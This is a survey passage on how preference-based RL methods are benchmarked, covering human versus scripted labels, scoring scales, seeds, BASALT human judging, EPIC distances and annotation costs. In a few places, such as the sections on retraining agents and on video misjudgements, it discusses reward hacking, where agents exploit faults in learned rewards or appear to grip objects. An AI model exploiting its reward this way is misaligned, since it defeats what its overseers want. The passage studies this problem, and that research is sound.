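The robot-hand average is the least informative in the table. On the expert recordings, IQL scored above 90 with every kind of label. On four door and hammer datasets, it scored below 7 with every kind, including the task reward, so it couldn't learn the tasks from that data. That leaves two datasets, both with the pen, where the crowd's labels scored 57 and 63, the script's 50 and 60, and the task reward 78 and 83. The crowd's labels did slightly better than the script's, but one of their standard deviations is 29.

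With only three seeds, one run can change an average greatly. On the expert hammer recordings, runs trained on the crowd's labels averaged 91 with a standard deviation of 62, while those trained on the script's labels averaged 127. Two runs at about 127 and one at about 19 would produce the crowd's numbers. The low run would then account for most of the four-point gap between crowd and script in the whole Adroit average.

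CQL scored about zero on all three expert datasets with the task reward, but more than 100 with either kind of preference label. The script used the task reward to produce its labels, so they can't be that much more informative than the reward itself. A fault in the task-reward runs, perhaps in the scale of the rewards, is a more likely cause.

In AntMaze, the three averages are within three points of each other, but scores on individual mazes vary more. In the large maze with varied starting points and goals, agents trained on the script's labels scored 49 and those trained on the crowd's labels scored 22, while those trained on the task reward scored only 30. An and colleagues avoided these mazes because of a bug in the environment.

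### Games and driving

Yuan and colleagues say that Atari agents trained on the crowd's labels consistently beat those trained on the script's. The crowd's average is higher in all five games, but there is a real difference only in Breakout and Q*bert. In Boxing, Enduro and Pong, the lead is much smaller than the standard deviation.

The Breakout result is puzzling because the workers were told to prefer the clip that scores more points, which is nearly the same goal as the script's. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice details that a sum of rewards misses. This may be partly because the clips are short. In two seconds of Breakout, the ball often hits no bricks or hits the same number in both clips, so the script has no basis for choosing, but a person can still see whether the paddle is about to reach the ball. If this is right, the result fits the idea that people judge clips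 by what is likely to happen next, and longer clips should narrow the gap between the script and the workers.

The driving tasks have an advantage over the others because their score doesn't come from the task reward. The hand-written task reward has eight parts, but the benchmark counts how often the car reaches its destination. A learned reward can therefore beat the hand-written one fairly, and it did in the left-turn scenario, with a success rate of 0.70 compared with 0.53. In one example, the car trained on the task reward hits a slow vehicle at the junction, while the car trained on the crowd's labels stops and waits.

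The hand-written reward may have been a weak baseline. It gives 20 points for reaching the goal and subtracts 40 for a collision. A car that stops within 20 metres of the goal receives its distance in metres divided by 5, up to a limit of 10. The researchers intended to encourage the car to get close, but the printed formula gives 4 points for stopping 20 metres short and 0.2 for stopping one metre short. The mistake may be only in the paper, but if it is in the program, the crowd's labels did better than a faulty reward. Either way, it illustrates why people want to learn rewards instead of writing them.

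The recordings were also fairly good. Each scenario has 800 runs by an agent that succeeds 40% to 80% of the time and 200 by one that succeeds at least 95% of the time, so overall between 51% and 84% of the recorded runs succeed. The three averages for the trained agents, from 0.63 to 0.71, fall within that range, and an agent that only copied the recordings might do about as well. Training an agent with a constant reward would settle this. Without that test, the left turn is the only scenario that gives much evidence for the crowd's labels.

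Yuan and colleagues describe the crowd-trained cars as more conservative and rule-following. The measurements support this only on the straight road, where these cars had an average speed of 12.6, compared with 13.7 for the cars trained on the task reward. At the left turn the crowd-trained cars were slightly faster, and measured comfort was almost the same in every scenario.

### Whose preferences the labels contain

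To test their labelling procedure, Yuan and colleagues labelled 300 segments from the left-turn task themselves. They then collected five groups of crowd answers, each covering 100 segments, under three conditions. Workers saw only the task description in the first condition and also saw the examples in the second. In the third, the answers had also passed the filter. Agreement with the researchers' labels rose at each stage and reached 98%.

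Part of the 98% agreement is automatic, because the filter discards labels from workers who disagree with the researchers too often. The instructions also left little to personal preference. For the left turn, workers were told to prefer a car that finishes over one that doesn't, a car that avoids a collision over one that crashes, and otherwise the faster car, with a tie if the speeds differ by less than 0.2 metres per second. A programmer could write these rules as a short script. The agreement therefore shows that workers can follow a rule, but not that they would drive the same way or want the same things from a car.

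The instructions for the walking robots also closely resemble a task reward with a few exceptions. Workers had to prefer the robot that travels further, unless it is falling or moving abnormally. This is a reasonable way to collect clean labels for a goal the researchers have already chosen, but it makes the collection much less useful for studying how people disagree, which is one of the main reasons for involving people.

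Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, nevertheless treat the same labels as the conflicting opinions of 100 annotators. Their reward model has four parts, called experts, and a router that mixes them:

$$\hat r_t(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\sigma)\, \hat r_t^k(\sigma)$$

Here $\hat r_t^k$ is the reward that expert $k$ gives at step $t$, and the weights $g_k$ add up to 1. The weights depend on the segment $\sigma$ but not on who judged it. If two workers give opposite answers about the same pair, the model still makes only one prediction, which can't match both. The model can apply different standards to different kinds of movement, which may well help, but it can't represent differences between people.

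They also varied the number of annotators from 10 to 100 and found that their model's score hardly changed, while a similar model with a single expert got worse. All conditions used the same number of pairs. If 100 people had shared 2,000 queries equally, ten of them would have answered only 200, so matching that number would mean discarding 90% of the labels in the 100-annotator condition. The paper doesn't explain how the number of pairs was kept equal or report how often the annotators disagreed.

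### The same labels in two laboratories

*PrefMoE* also lets readers check whether published labels make results comparable. Both groups trained IQL on the crowd's labels for the same eight datasets and included an ordinary reward model that scores each step separately.

| Dataset | Ordinary model, Uni-RLHF | Ordinary model, *PrefMoE* | New model, *PrefMoE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 91.0 | 69.9 | 83.7 |
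| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 38.0 | 35.0 | 56.3 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 109.4 | 96.4 | 108.4 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 67.3 | 68.3 | 79.1 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 94.3 | 67.0 | 87.6 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 87.1 | 27.5 | 85.8 |
| antmaze-medium-play | 72.3 | 44.8 | 65.1 |
| antmaze-large-play | 49.9 | 6.4 | 44.8 |
| Average | 76.2 | 51.9 | 76.4 |

In *PrefMoE*, the new model beats the ordinary one by 24 points, but it beats the ordinary model's 2024 scores by only 0.2. The ordinary model evidently did much worse in the second laboratory, and better tuning might have closed most of the gap. The two papers also report opposite results on hopper-medium-replay. In Uni-RLHF the simple model succeeded and the transformer failed, while in *PrefMoE* the simple model failed and both transformers succeeded.

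*PrefMoE* explains at length why the single-expert model does better on antmaze-medium-play, but its own table shows the new model ahead there, 65.1 to 60.4. Publishing the labels removes one source of variation, but the reward model's training, the offline algorithm's settings and the number of seeds can still vary. Researchers who reuse Uni-RLHF should therefore report the original baseline scores next to their own.

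### Smaller sets and their second lives

Researchers also reuse the expert labels from Preference Transformer. An and colleagues added labels for two of D4RL's kitchen datasets when they tested DPPO, and Choi and colleagues published human labels for a Meta-World task in which the robot arm presses a button from above. *PrefMoE* also uses a set of labels from ten annotators for five Meta-World tasks.

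Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, reuse the Preference Transformer labels for locomotion and the robot hand, and the DPPO labels for the kitchen, with 100 to 500 pairs per dataset. Their method, SARA, learns a summary of all the preferred clips together and rewards the agent for behaving similarly, rather than fitting a reward to each pair. One wrong label then changes the summary only a little. To test this, they flip 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels that aren't ties. These flips add to the labellers' own mistakes, which remain in the "0%" condition.

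On six locomotion and kitchen datasets, adding 40% label errors lowered SARA's average score from 77.8 to 70.7 and Preference Transformer's from 76.8 to 61.2. SARA seems more robust, but both results are surprisingly good given how badly PEBBLE did online with 40% of its labels flipped.

Rajaram and colleagues also measured the correlation between the learned reward and the task reward at each step, which may help explain the difference. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relation. The table shows some of the results for Preference Transformer.

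| Dataset | Labels flipped | Correlation with task reward | Agent's score | Score with task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay | 0% | 0.04 | 74.5 | 92.3 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 0% | -0.09 | 89.6 | 80.8 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 40% | -0.14 | 93.7 | 107.6 |
| kitchen-partial | 40% | -0.15 | 50.9 | 44.9 |

In three of the four rows, the learned reward is slightly opposed to the task reward, yet in two of those three the agent still does better than one trained on the task reward. Rajaram and colleagues suggest that rewards learned from good labels can be better for training than the task reward when the recordings are full of expert behaviour. That can't explain the results in the rows with 40% label errors. The simpler explanation is that agents do well on these datasets by imitating the recorded behaviour and being cautious, whatever the labels contain.

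A learned reward could credit the agent for progress a few steps earlier than the task reward does, which would lower the correlation between them without making the learned reward a worse training signal. A run with every reward set to zero would show whether a low correlation comes from this difference in timing or from a poor learned reward.

Rajaram and colleagues justify the measure by saying that the labellers' instructions closely match the task rewards. For hopper, both favour speed and stability. This match makes the task reward a fair standard for these labels, but it also means the labels were never meant to express a goal that the environment's designers had missed.

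Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, avoid D4RL for their main experiments because of the survival instinct, and instead use 16 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite with labels from a scripted teacher. For human labels, they have to rely on existing ones, which are the Preference Transformer labels for the D4RL pen and the Meta-World labels from Choi and colleagues. Researchers can easily get human labels for datasets that may not need labels, but datasets that do need them seldom have human ones, only scripted ones.

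The button task is the exception, because an agent needs a good reward to learn it from Choi and colleagues' replay recordings. With human labels, Yang and colleagues' method succeeded 71.2% of the time and LiRE 70.0%, a difference much smaller than the standard deviations of about 9 points.

On the pen datasets, by contrast, LiRE scored 4.5 and 14.4, while Yang and colleagues' method scored 70.2 and 89.0. Yang and colleagues attribute LiRE's low scores to the fixed set of pairs. LiRE needs the same segments to appear in many comparisons to build its ranked list, and separate pairs rarely share segments. For a similar reason, they left out two methods that choose their own queries. A fixed collection can test how well a method uses the answers it is given, but it can't test a method whose main advantage is choosing better queries.

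### Feedback while the agent acts

Uni-RLHF can also collect labels during online training. The agent keeps learning while people provide labels, and the program retrains the reward model after every 50. With 200 labels in total, a two-legged walker learned to do repeated front flips. As with the backflips of 2017, the only evidence is video, because there is no task reward for flipping.

RLHF-Blender, which Metz and colleagues released in 2023, is another interactive interface for studying several kinds of human feedback. Yuan and colleagues say it was hard to extend to more environments and had not yet gone through a user study, but they were describing a rival to their own tool, which appeared at about the same time. An interface alone provides no labels for comparing methods.

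*Pref-GUIDE* uses data from an earlier study, GUIDE, in which 50 people scored agents while watching them act. The three tasks were bowling, finding a treasure and playing hide and seek, and the agents saw only images. Each person gave 5 minutes of feedback on bowling and 10 on each of the other tasks, which adds up to about 21 hours across all 50 people. Scores could take any value from -1 to 1. While people were scoring them, the agents learned from the scores combined with a reward at the end of the episode.

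*Pref-GUIDE* studies reward models that replace human evaluators once they stop giving feedback. Raw scores make these models unreliable because people's standards seem to shift. For example, someone may praise an agent for exploring at first and later mark it down for the same behaviour. The paper supports this with plots in which one person gives similar clips very different scores. The plots are evidence of inconsistency, but they don't show when each score was given, so they can't distinguish a change in standards from random error.

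The method compares scores only within five seconds of each other because it assumes that standards hardly change in that time. Each five-second window contains 10 scored clips, which form 45 pairs. The clip with the higher score wins unless the difference is less than 5% of the scale, which counts as a tie. Ten minutes of scoring gives 1,200 clips, and moving the window forward one clip at a time gives nearly 11,000 different pairs, more than five times the number of comparisons in a Uni-RLHF dataset. But these pairs overlap heavily, so they contain much less information than 11,000 separate answers. The method also never directly compares a clip from the first minute with one from the ninth.

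The voting version first trains a separate reward model for each person. These models then compare the same pairs of clips, and a final reward model learns from their combined votes. If 35 of 50 models favoured one clip, for example, the final label could reflect a 70% preference instead of a certain win. The paper reports that, on the more complex tasks, this version beat even a detailed reward written by experts. Voting reduces the influence of a distracted or careless person, but it also reduces the influence of someone with an unusual goal.

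For a benchmark, the main advantage of these data is that each person's scores remain separate, so a researcher can measure how much the result depends on who gave the scores. This isn't possible with labels already filtered towards one standard. The data also include copies of the agents and their past experience, saved when feedback stopped, so different methods can continue from the same point.

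## How results are scored

Whoever provides the labels, researchers have to measure how well the trained agent performs, and nearly all the results so far use the task reward. Benchmarks convert that reward into scores in different ways, so the same agent can look excellent on one scale and poor on another.

### Scales

Lee and colleagues' B-Pref normalises an agent's return by dividing it by the return of an agent trained on the task reward. On walker-walk, Choi and colleagues' agents returned 840 with the task reward and 190 with a reward of zero. An agent that had learned nothing about the task would therefore score 190/840, or 0.23. When both returns are negative, a worse agent gets a higher score. If the reference agent returns -200, for example, an agent that returns -400 scores 2. Lee and colleagues did give the reference agents the same exploration phase as the preference learners,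 so neither gained an advantage from it.

D4RL's scale runs from a random agent at 0 to an expert at 100. On halfcheetah-medium, Shin and colleagues' agent trained with a constant average reward returned 3,984.4. Their random agent returned -285.8 and D4RL's expert 12,135, so the score is 4,270.2/12,420.8, or 34 out of 100. B-Pref divides an agent's return by that of the same algorithm trained on the task reward, which was 4,096.0 here, so the same agent would score 0.97. The agent is far from expert, but the algorithm could hardly have learned more from those recordings. Someone who saw only the 0.97 might credit a reward model, which this agent didn't have.

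A success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent finishes the task, such as 20 out of 25, or 80%. It doesn't depend on the scale of the reward, but it counts an agent that nearly finishes the same as one that never moves. It is also imprecise when there are few episodes. In this example, the standard error is 8 percentage points.

Researchers can also plot any of these scores against the number of queries, since the ranking of methods can depend on it. In Choi and colleagues' tests, Shin and colleagues' method did slightly better than an ordinary reward model with 500 queries but slightly worse with 1,000. At four seconds per answer, a person would need about half an hour to answer the additional 500 queries.

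### Seeds and averages

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can end very differently, so the choice of average matters. The interquartile mean leaves out the lowest and highest quarter of the runs and averages the rest. If eight runs score 5, 60, 70, 72, 76, 78, 80 and 95, the ordinary mean is 67 and the interquartile mean is (70 + 72 + 76 + 78)/4, or 74. The interquartile mean is higher mainly because it excludes the run that scored 5. But a method could fail completely in a quarter of its runs without any effect on the score, which potential users would want to know. Lee and colleagues also publish the ordinary mean and the median.

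Three seeds per method are seldom enough to show which of two methods is better. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, about what Yang and colleagues found on the button task. Two equally good methods, run three times each, would then differ by more than 5 points in over half of all comparisons. A 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 23 points either way. With ten seeds per method it would extend about 9 points, and narrowing it to 5 points would take about 32 seeds per method. Averaging over many datasets makes the overall result more precise, but doesn't help with claims about a single dataset.

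Lee and colleagues estimate their intervals by bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw ten runs at random from their ten, allowing repeats, and see how much the average changes. Bootstrapping works badly with three runs. One draw in 27 (3.7%) picks the worst run all three times, which is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end. The same is true of the best run, so the interval stretches from the worst run to the best. If scores are spread symmetrically, it contains the true average only 75% of the time.

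An interval over seeds also leaves out variation between labellers. In Uni-RLHF, every run on a dataset learns from the same crowd's answers, and a different crowd might have shifted the scores of all the runs together. Measuring this would require labels from several separate groups.

### The same reward for labels and scores

When an experiment uses the task reward both to answer the queries and to score the agent, the score measures how well a method recovers a known function. This is worth testing, because a method that fails with perfect answers probably won't succeed with people's. But a perfect score is no evidence that the agent does what people want, because the experiment used no human preferences.

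The task reward can also help a method during tuning. Lee and colleagues tuned every algorithm separately for each environment, presumably using the task reward or, for the robot arm, the success rate. Someone who wants to teach a robot a new task would usually have neither measure available for tuning.

When the labels come from people, a method can get a lower task reward because it learned what they want. Suppose the task reward is 1 point per metre, and people also care whether the robot stays upright. One agent covers 10 metres and falls at the end, while another covers 8 metres and stays up. A method that learned exactly what people wanted would produce the second agent and score 20% less than one that produced the first.

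Such scores are hard to interpret. In Metcalf and colleagues' study, a crowd-trained agent earned 80% of the reference agent's reward but ran instead of walking. The missing 20% could be due to a failure to learn, or to a gait that the crowd liked and the task reward doesn't favour. If the task reward doesn't penalise running, the 80% may even be too high, since people who asked for a walk might reject a run. Metcalf and colleagues didn't ask anyone to judge the finished agents, which would have helped to settle this.

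### People as judges: MineRL BASALT

MineRL BASALT, a competition held in 2021 and 2022, has people judge the finished agents. In its main tasks, set in the video game Minecraft, agents have to find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, build a pen for two animals beside a village house, or build a new house in the village's style. Each task comes with a short English description and recordings of people doing it, but no reward function, because nobody knows how to program a test for whether a picture is scenic.

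The judges watch videos of two agents attempting the same task and say which did better, or call it a draw. A rating system called TrueSkill turns these answers into scores. It resembles the Elo ratings used in chess, in which a win raises one player's rating and lowers the other's, by more if the win was unexpected. TrueSkill also estimates how uncertain each rating is, so a new agent's rating changes faster than that of one that has already been compared many times.

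To combine the tasks, the organisers rescale an agent's rating $x$ on each task and then average the results:

$$\hat x = \frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the agents' ratings on that task. The original plan in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) was to divide by $\sigma$ alone. If all the agents are about equally bad at building houses and $\sigma$ is only 0.2, a meaningless lead of 0.3 would become 1.5 and could decide the competition. With a minimum divisor of 1, the lead stays at 0.3.

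In 2021 the three best teams scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) concede in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that a second round of judging might have ranked them differently. The public leaderboard, which had too few comparisons, had shown a completely different ranking. The scores also depend on which other agents take part. Team KAIROS won in 2021 with 0.67 and got -0.36 in 2022 with a different method. Its opponents had also changed, so the two scores can't be used to tell which of its agents was better.

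The table gives some of the 2022 results, from Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*.

| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better human player | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Other human player | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (winner) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
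| UniTeam (second) | 0.56 | -0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Behavioural cloning | -0.43 | -0.23 | -0.19 | -0.42 | -0.32 |
| KAIROS | -0.35 | -0.32 | -0.41 | -0.36 | -0.36 |
| KABasalt | -0.57 | -0.23 | -0.41 | -0.31 | -0.38 |
| Random agent | -1.80 | -1.29 | -1.14 | -1.16 | -1.35 |

(The text gives GoUp's total as 2.09, but its four scores add up to 2.91.)

KAIROS and KABasalt built their methods around human preferences, and both finished slightly below the cloning baseline. This is weak evidence against learning from preferences, because the competition compares whole systems. GoUp won by combining image recognition with hand-written scripts, including fixed sequences of actions for putting up walls and doors. A researcher comparing ways of learning a reward would have to keep the rest of the system the same.

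The judges also compare individual trained agents, so more comparisons make an agent's rating more certain but don't show whether the same method would produce an equally good agent with another seed. In 2021 the organisers retrained the agents in contention for a prize, to check for rule-breaking, and found that they behaved much as before. This is much weaker evidence of a method's consistency than ten rated runs would be.

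*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) presents the judgements from 2022 as a public dataset and starting leaderboard. The dataset contains 3,049 comparisons of 17 players, which 65 paid workers made in 273 hours. Researchers can have people compare a new agent's videos with the stored ones, without repeating the old comparisons. Collecting the data cost $14,849, or nearly $5 per comparison, several hundred times the 2017 estimate for a training label. The workers watched whole attempts, answered several questions about each pair and explained their choices in writing. The explanations helped the organisers find and remove 417 careless answers.

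Each player appears in about 359 comparisons on average. Adding one agent with the same number of comparisons would cost about $1,750 and take 32 hours of work. Rating ten seeds of one method would cost ten times as much, though a rougher rating would need fewer comparisons.

The original proposal acknowledged that a low human rating doesn't show why an agent did badly, and the extra questions help with this. For example, GoUp's agent made waterfalls nearly as often as the human players but did badly at choosing a location and taking the picture, which a success rate for making waterfalls would not have shown.

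Human judges can also fail to separate agents. In 2021, 80% of their answers were draws, compared with between 28% and 44% in 2022, depending on the task. The agents had improved, but the organisers had also switched from contractors to crowd workers, and either change could explain the drop.

The bigger practical problem is the wait for a result. Shah and colleagues' competition received 271 submissions, while a sister competition with a programmed reward received 1,190. They suspect that the lack of a reward function put teams off, because teams couldn't easily tell whether a change had helped. *BEDD* therefore suggests training a program on the human comparisons to give quick feedback during development, with people still making the final judgement. That program would be a reward model fitted to preferences, so an agent could learn to exploit its errors in the same way.

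### Accuracy on unseen labels

A check that takes much less work is to set some labelled pairs aside and count how often the learned reward gives the higher total to the preferred segment. This needs no trained agent, and it needs no task reward, so it works for goals nobody can program. Measuring an accuracy of about 85% to within 2 points takes roughly 1,200 pairs, or 80 minutes of labelling at four seconds per pair. The highest score worth aiming for depends on how many labels are wrong. If 10% of them are random slips, even a perfect reward function will score only 90%.

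A reward model can predict preferences accurately and still fail to train a good agent. In the 2021 BASALT competition, team NotYourRL's reward model predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but training on it didn't visibly improve the agent's behaviour. The team had run out of time to collect human answers, so it labelled the clips by rule, ranking clips of people above clips of the agent, clips of the agent above clips of a random player, and later clips above earlier ones. A model can learn to recognise human play from such easy pairs without learning what makes a good animal pen, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence that it will train a good agent.

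The pairs set aside for testing also tend to show the same kind of behaviour as the training pairs. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward function that closely matched the true one on familiar steps in a small grid world, although it had learned to respond to the wrong features. When the researchers changed the environment, its outputs became badly distorted. It would still have led an agent to the goal in one changed version, but in another it would have led the agent to an object that destroyed the goal. The reward function was fitted to exact reward values, which contain more information than preferences, so preference labels are unlikely to prevent the problem.

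### Comparing reward functions directly

Accuracy measures only whether the order is right. A reward function that puts a disaster just below a mediocre result gets a perfect score, as in DERAIL's RiskyPath task. Researchers with access to the task reward can compare the learned reward with it directly. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change the best policy, and neither does shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. The agent gains a bonus for reaching a promising state and loses it on leaving.

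Gleave and colleagues designed a distance, EPIC, that ignores both kinds of difference. It first converts each reward function $R$ to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\right]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. The added terms cancel any shaping. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two standard forms over a chosen set of steps, the distance is

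$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Equivalent rewards have a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0. A correlation of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5, and exactly opposite rewards have a distance of 1.

In Rajaram and colleagues' tests, the agents did well even though the learned rewards had almost no correlation with the task reward. One possible explanation was that the learned reward credits progress earlier. EPIC could help to test this, because giving a state's reward on arrival instead of on departure is a form of shaping, which EPIC ignores. If the EPIC distance between the learned and task rewards were still large, this difference in timing wouldn't explain the low correlation.

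The calculation needs no further labels or agent training, but its result depends on the chosen steps. Pairing states at random produces impossible steps, such as a robot jumping across the room, for which a learned reward is more or less arbitrary. Wulfe and colleagues (2022) proposed a variant that uses only steps that are roughly possible. A correlation is also an average, so it can hide rare, large errors. If a learned reward is perfect except on one step in a thousand, where it is too high by five standard deviations, the distance is only about 0.08, but an agent that finds this step may repeat it forever.

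Using EPIC to measure distance from the task reward has the same problem, because a large distance could be a good sign if people wanted something else. With human labels, it might be better to use EPIC to measure the distance between the rewards learned from two crowds, or from a crowd and a script, without treating either as correct.

### Training a new agent on the learned reward

In online learning, the agent and the reward function are trained together, but the score covers only the agent. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) test the reward function separately. They freeze it, train a new agent on it from scratch, and measure how much task reward that agent collects.

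They tested this on HalfCheetah with a scripted teacher that answers by the Bradley-Terry formula. They varied how long the original agent trained during reward learning, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they learned ten reward functions and trained five new agents on each. The longer the original agents trained, the more task reward they collected and the less the new agents collected. Ranking the settings by the usual score would therefore put the least reusable reward functions first.

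The likely cause is the choice of clips. An agent that trains for longer between queries soon produces mostly good behaviour, so few labels compare bad behaviour with mediocre behaviour. A new agent starts out bad and gets little guidance on how to improve. The original agent no longer needed that guidance because it had learned the early stages from earlier versions of the reward.

A second experiment used a grid with two rooms, in which the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. With the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as its original. The original agents scored about the same either way, so the usual score would not have shown the benefit. The original agents rarely visited the outer room, where a single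 network sometimes predicts a very high reward by accident, and averaging makes these errors smaller.

Both environments are simple, and in the grid, training the original agent for longer didn't make failures noticeably worse. A fragile reward function matters to anyone who later wants to train a different robot or use a better algorithm, but McKinney and colleagues accept that it may not matter to someone who only wants the original agent and can discard the reward function.

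A more recent test had better results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a faulty reward function rather than learning one from scratch. New agents trained on the corrected rewards did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, blood-sugar monitoring and a pandemic. But in the blood-sugar task, performance got worse when a new agent trained for many more steps than the researchers had used while correcting the reward. They sensibly recommend training new agents for the same number of steps, but the corrected reward still has a fault that an agent can learn to exploit with longer training.

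Retraining needs no new labels, but it multiplies the computing required. McKinney and colleagues trained 50 new agents per setting in addition to the original ten. Offline benchmarks already fit the reward first and then train a new agent on it, but a pessimistic offline agent stays close to the recordings and so avoids the places where the learned reward is most likely to be wrong. Letting a new agent explore the simulator with the same reward would be a much harder test. For goals without a task reward, people could compare videos of the original and retrained agents, in the way BASALT judges compare agents.

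## The case for real annotators in several environments

RLHF is meant for tasks where a person knows what they want but nobody has a reward function. A scripted teacher needs a reward function, so benchmarks that use scripted teachers don't test methods in the situation they are meant for. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues argue that scripted feedback should remain a core part of evaluation, because it is cheap and treats every method alike, but that methods should also be tested with people.

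### What scripts can't show

Most scripted teachers judge by total reward, as the usual reward model assumes people do, so a good score doesn't show how much worse a method performs when that assumption is false. If one method assumes that people judge by total reward and another assumes that they judge by regret, each would probably score better with a script that matches its assumption. The choice of script could therefore largely determine which method wins.

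People also behave in ways that scripts usually don't. They get tired, misread the instructions, or repeat the same answer to finish sooner. A mediocre clip can look good to them after a bad one. They answer at uneven speeds, and in the 2017 experiments one labeller who departed from the usual schedule disrupted training on one task.

A programmer could simulate much of this. A teacher that makes more errors after its hundredth answer or takes a minute to reply would be easy to write. But researchers have to watch real people get tired to learn when the errors start and which pairs they affect. Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no study that had measured fatigue in feedback for reinforcement learning.

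Some of the annotators' errors also depend on what the agent learns to do. In one early project, people judged depth badly from flat video, and the learned reward did not capture the behaviour they wanted. On video, a robot hand in front of an object can look much like a hand gripping it. An agent trained on such judgments is rewarded for appearing to grip the object, an error that a script reading exact positions would never make.

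The difference between scripted and human labels depends on the task. In Metcalf and colleagues' study, the scripted labels' lead after the last round was 0.35 for standing but only 0.07 for running. Testing just one of these tasks would have suggested either that scripts are badly misleading or that the choice of labels hardly matters, so one environment can't settle the question, however many people label it.

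### What is lost with people

The main objections to human labels are that they cost money, slow down development, are hard to reproduce and have no known right answers.

The delay matters most while a researcher is still developing a method, because they may try a hundred settings in a week and can't recruit a new group of annotators for each one.

Reproducing a human study is also harder than rerunning code, because another laboratory can follow the same protocol and still recruit different people. For one experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, the researchers wanted ten people per group. They couldn't find a tenth person who passed the comprehension test before the participant pool might have changed, so they stopped at nine.

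Failures are harder to diagnose when there is no right answer, because the problem may lie in the labels instead of the reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a language study in which paid workers agreed with the researchers on 38% of sentiment judgements and 46% of summaries. The researchers agreed with one another on only 60% of a small subset.

These are good reasons to develop methods with scripts, but weaker reasons to publish only scripted results, because anyone who uses the method will also face the last two difficulties. A benchmark that removes those difficulties gives results that are easier to interpret, partly because it leaves out some of the problem.

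### What the labels cost

The price depends mostly on how many people judge each pair. Metcalf and colleagues' design called for 50 judgements on each of 200 pairs, in each of ten rounds for each of three tasks, or 300,000 judgements in total. A set of 2,000 pairs, the usual size in Uni-RLHF, needs 2,000 judgements if each pair is judged once.

Published rates of pay vary widely. At four seconds per answer and $15 an hour, a judgement costs 1.7 cents, not counting the time people need to learn the task. *Influencing Humans* paid $3.75 for a session with lessons, 50 comparisons and a test of understanding, or 7.5 cents per comparison. The researchers discarded the answers of 33 of the 60 people, so if they paid everyone, each usable answer cost about 17 cents. Comparing answers from language models takes more reading, and in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) crowd workers did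 this at a total cost of 30 cents per pair.

| Basis | Cost per judgement | 300,000 judgements | 2,000 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four seconds at $15 an hour | 1.7 cents | $5,000 | $33 |
| Grid world, with lessons | 7.5 cents | $22,500 | $150 |
| Grid world, counting discarded answers | 17 cents | $50,000 | $333 |
| Language-model answers | 30 cents | $90,000 | $600 |

Most laboratories can have each pair in a fixed dataset labelled once, but not by 50 people, which would also be wasteful for training a reward model. Suppose each person is right 80% of the time, errors are independent, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. One answer then gives 0.28 bits of information about the correct label. Five answers to the same pair give only 0.76 bits in total, because the later answers partly repeat the earlier ones. With 10,000 judgements, labelling 10,000 pairs once gives about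 2,800 bits, while labelling 2,000 pairs five times gives about 1,500.

Measuring disagreement and building a reliable test set require repeated judgements of the same pairs. A benchmark can do both by having one person judge each training pair and many people judge each pair in a smaller test set.

Online learning is much more expensive because each run needs answers to its own set of queries. Comparing five methods in three environments, with ten runs per combination and 500 queries per run, takes 5 × 3 × 10 × 500 = 75,000 answers, even if only one person answers each query.

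The number of answers is also an imperfect measure of human effort. If one method needs 500 easy comparisons at four seconds each, and another needs 300 hard ones at ten seconds each, the second uses fewer labels but takes 50 minutes instead of 33. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend measuring labelling time as well, which requires a study with people. They mention evidence that one query rule based on information gain gives people easier questions than another rule, an advantage that scripted tests can't detect.

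### Stored answers and live ones

Stored labels are a poor test of how a method chooses queries, because most of the pairs it would ask about have no label. A dataset of a million steps contains 10,000 separate 100-step segments, which form about 50 million pairs. If people have labelled 2,000 of them, a method that chose freely would hit a labelled pair about once in 25,000 tries. The problem is worse for online agents, because no stored label covers their new behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues focus their broader survey of RLHF on methods that gather feedback online while the agent keeps learning, and stored labels do not test this process.

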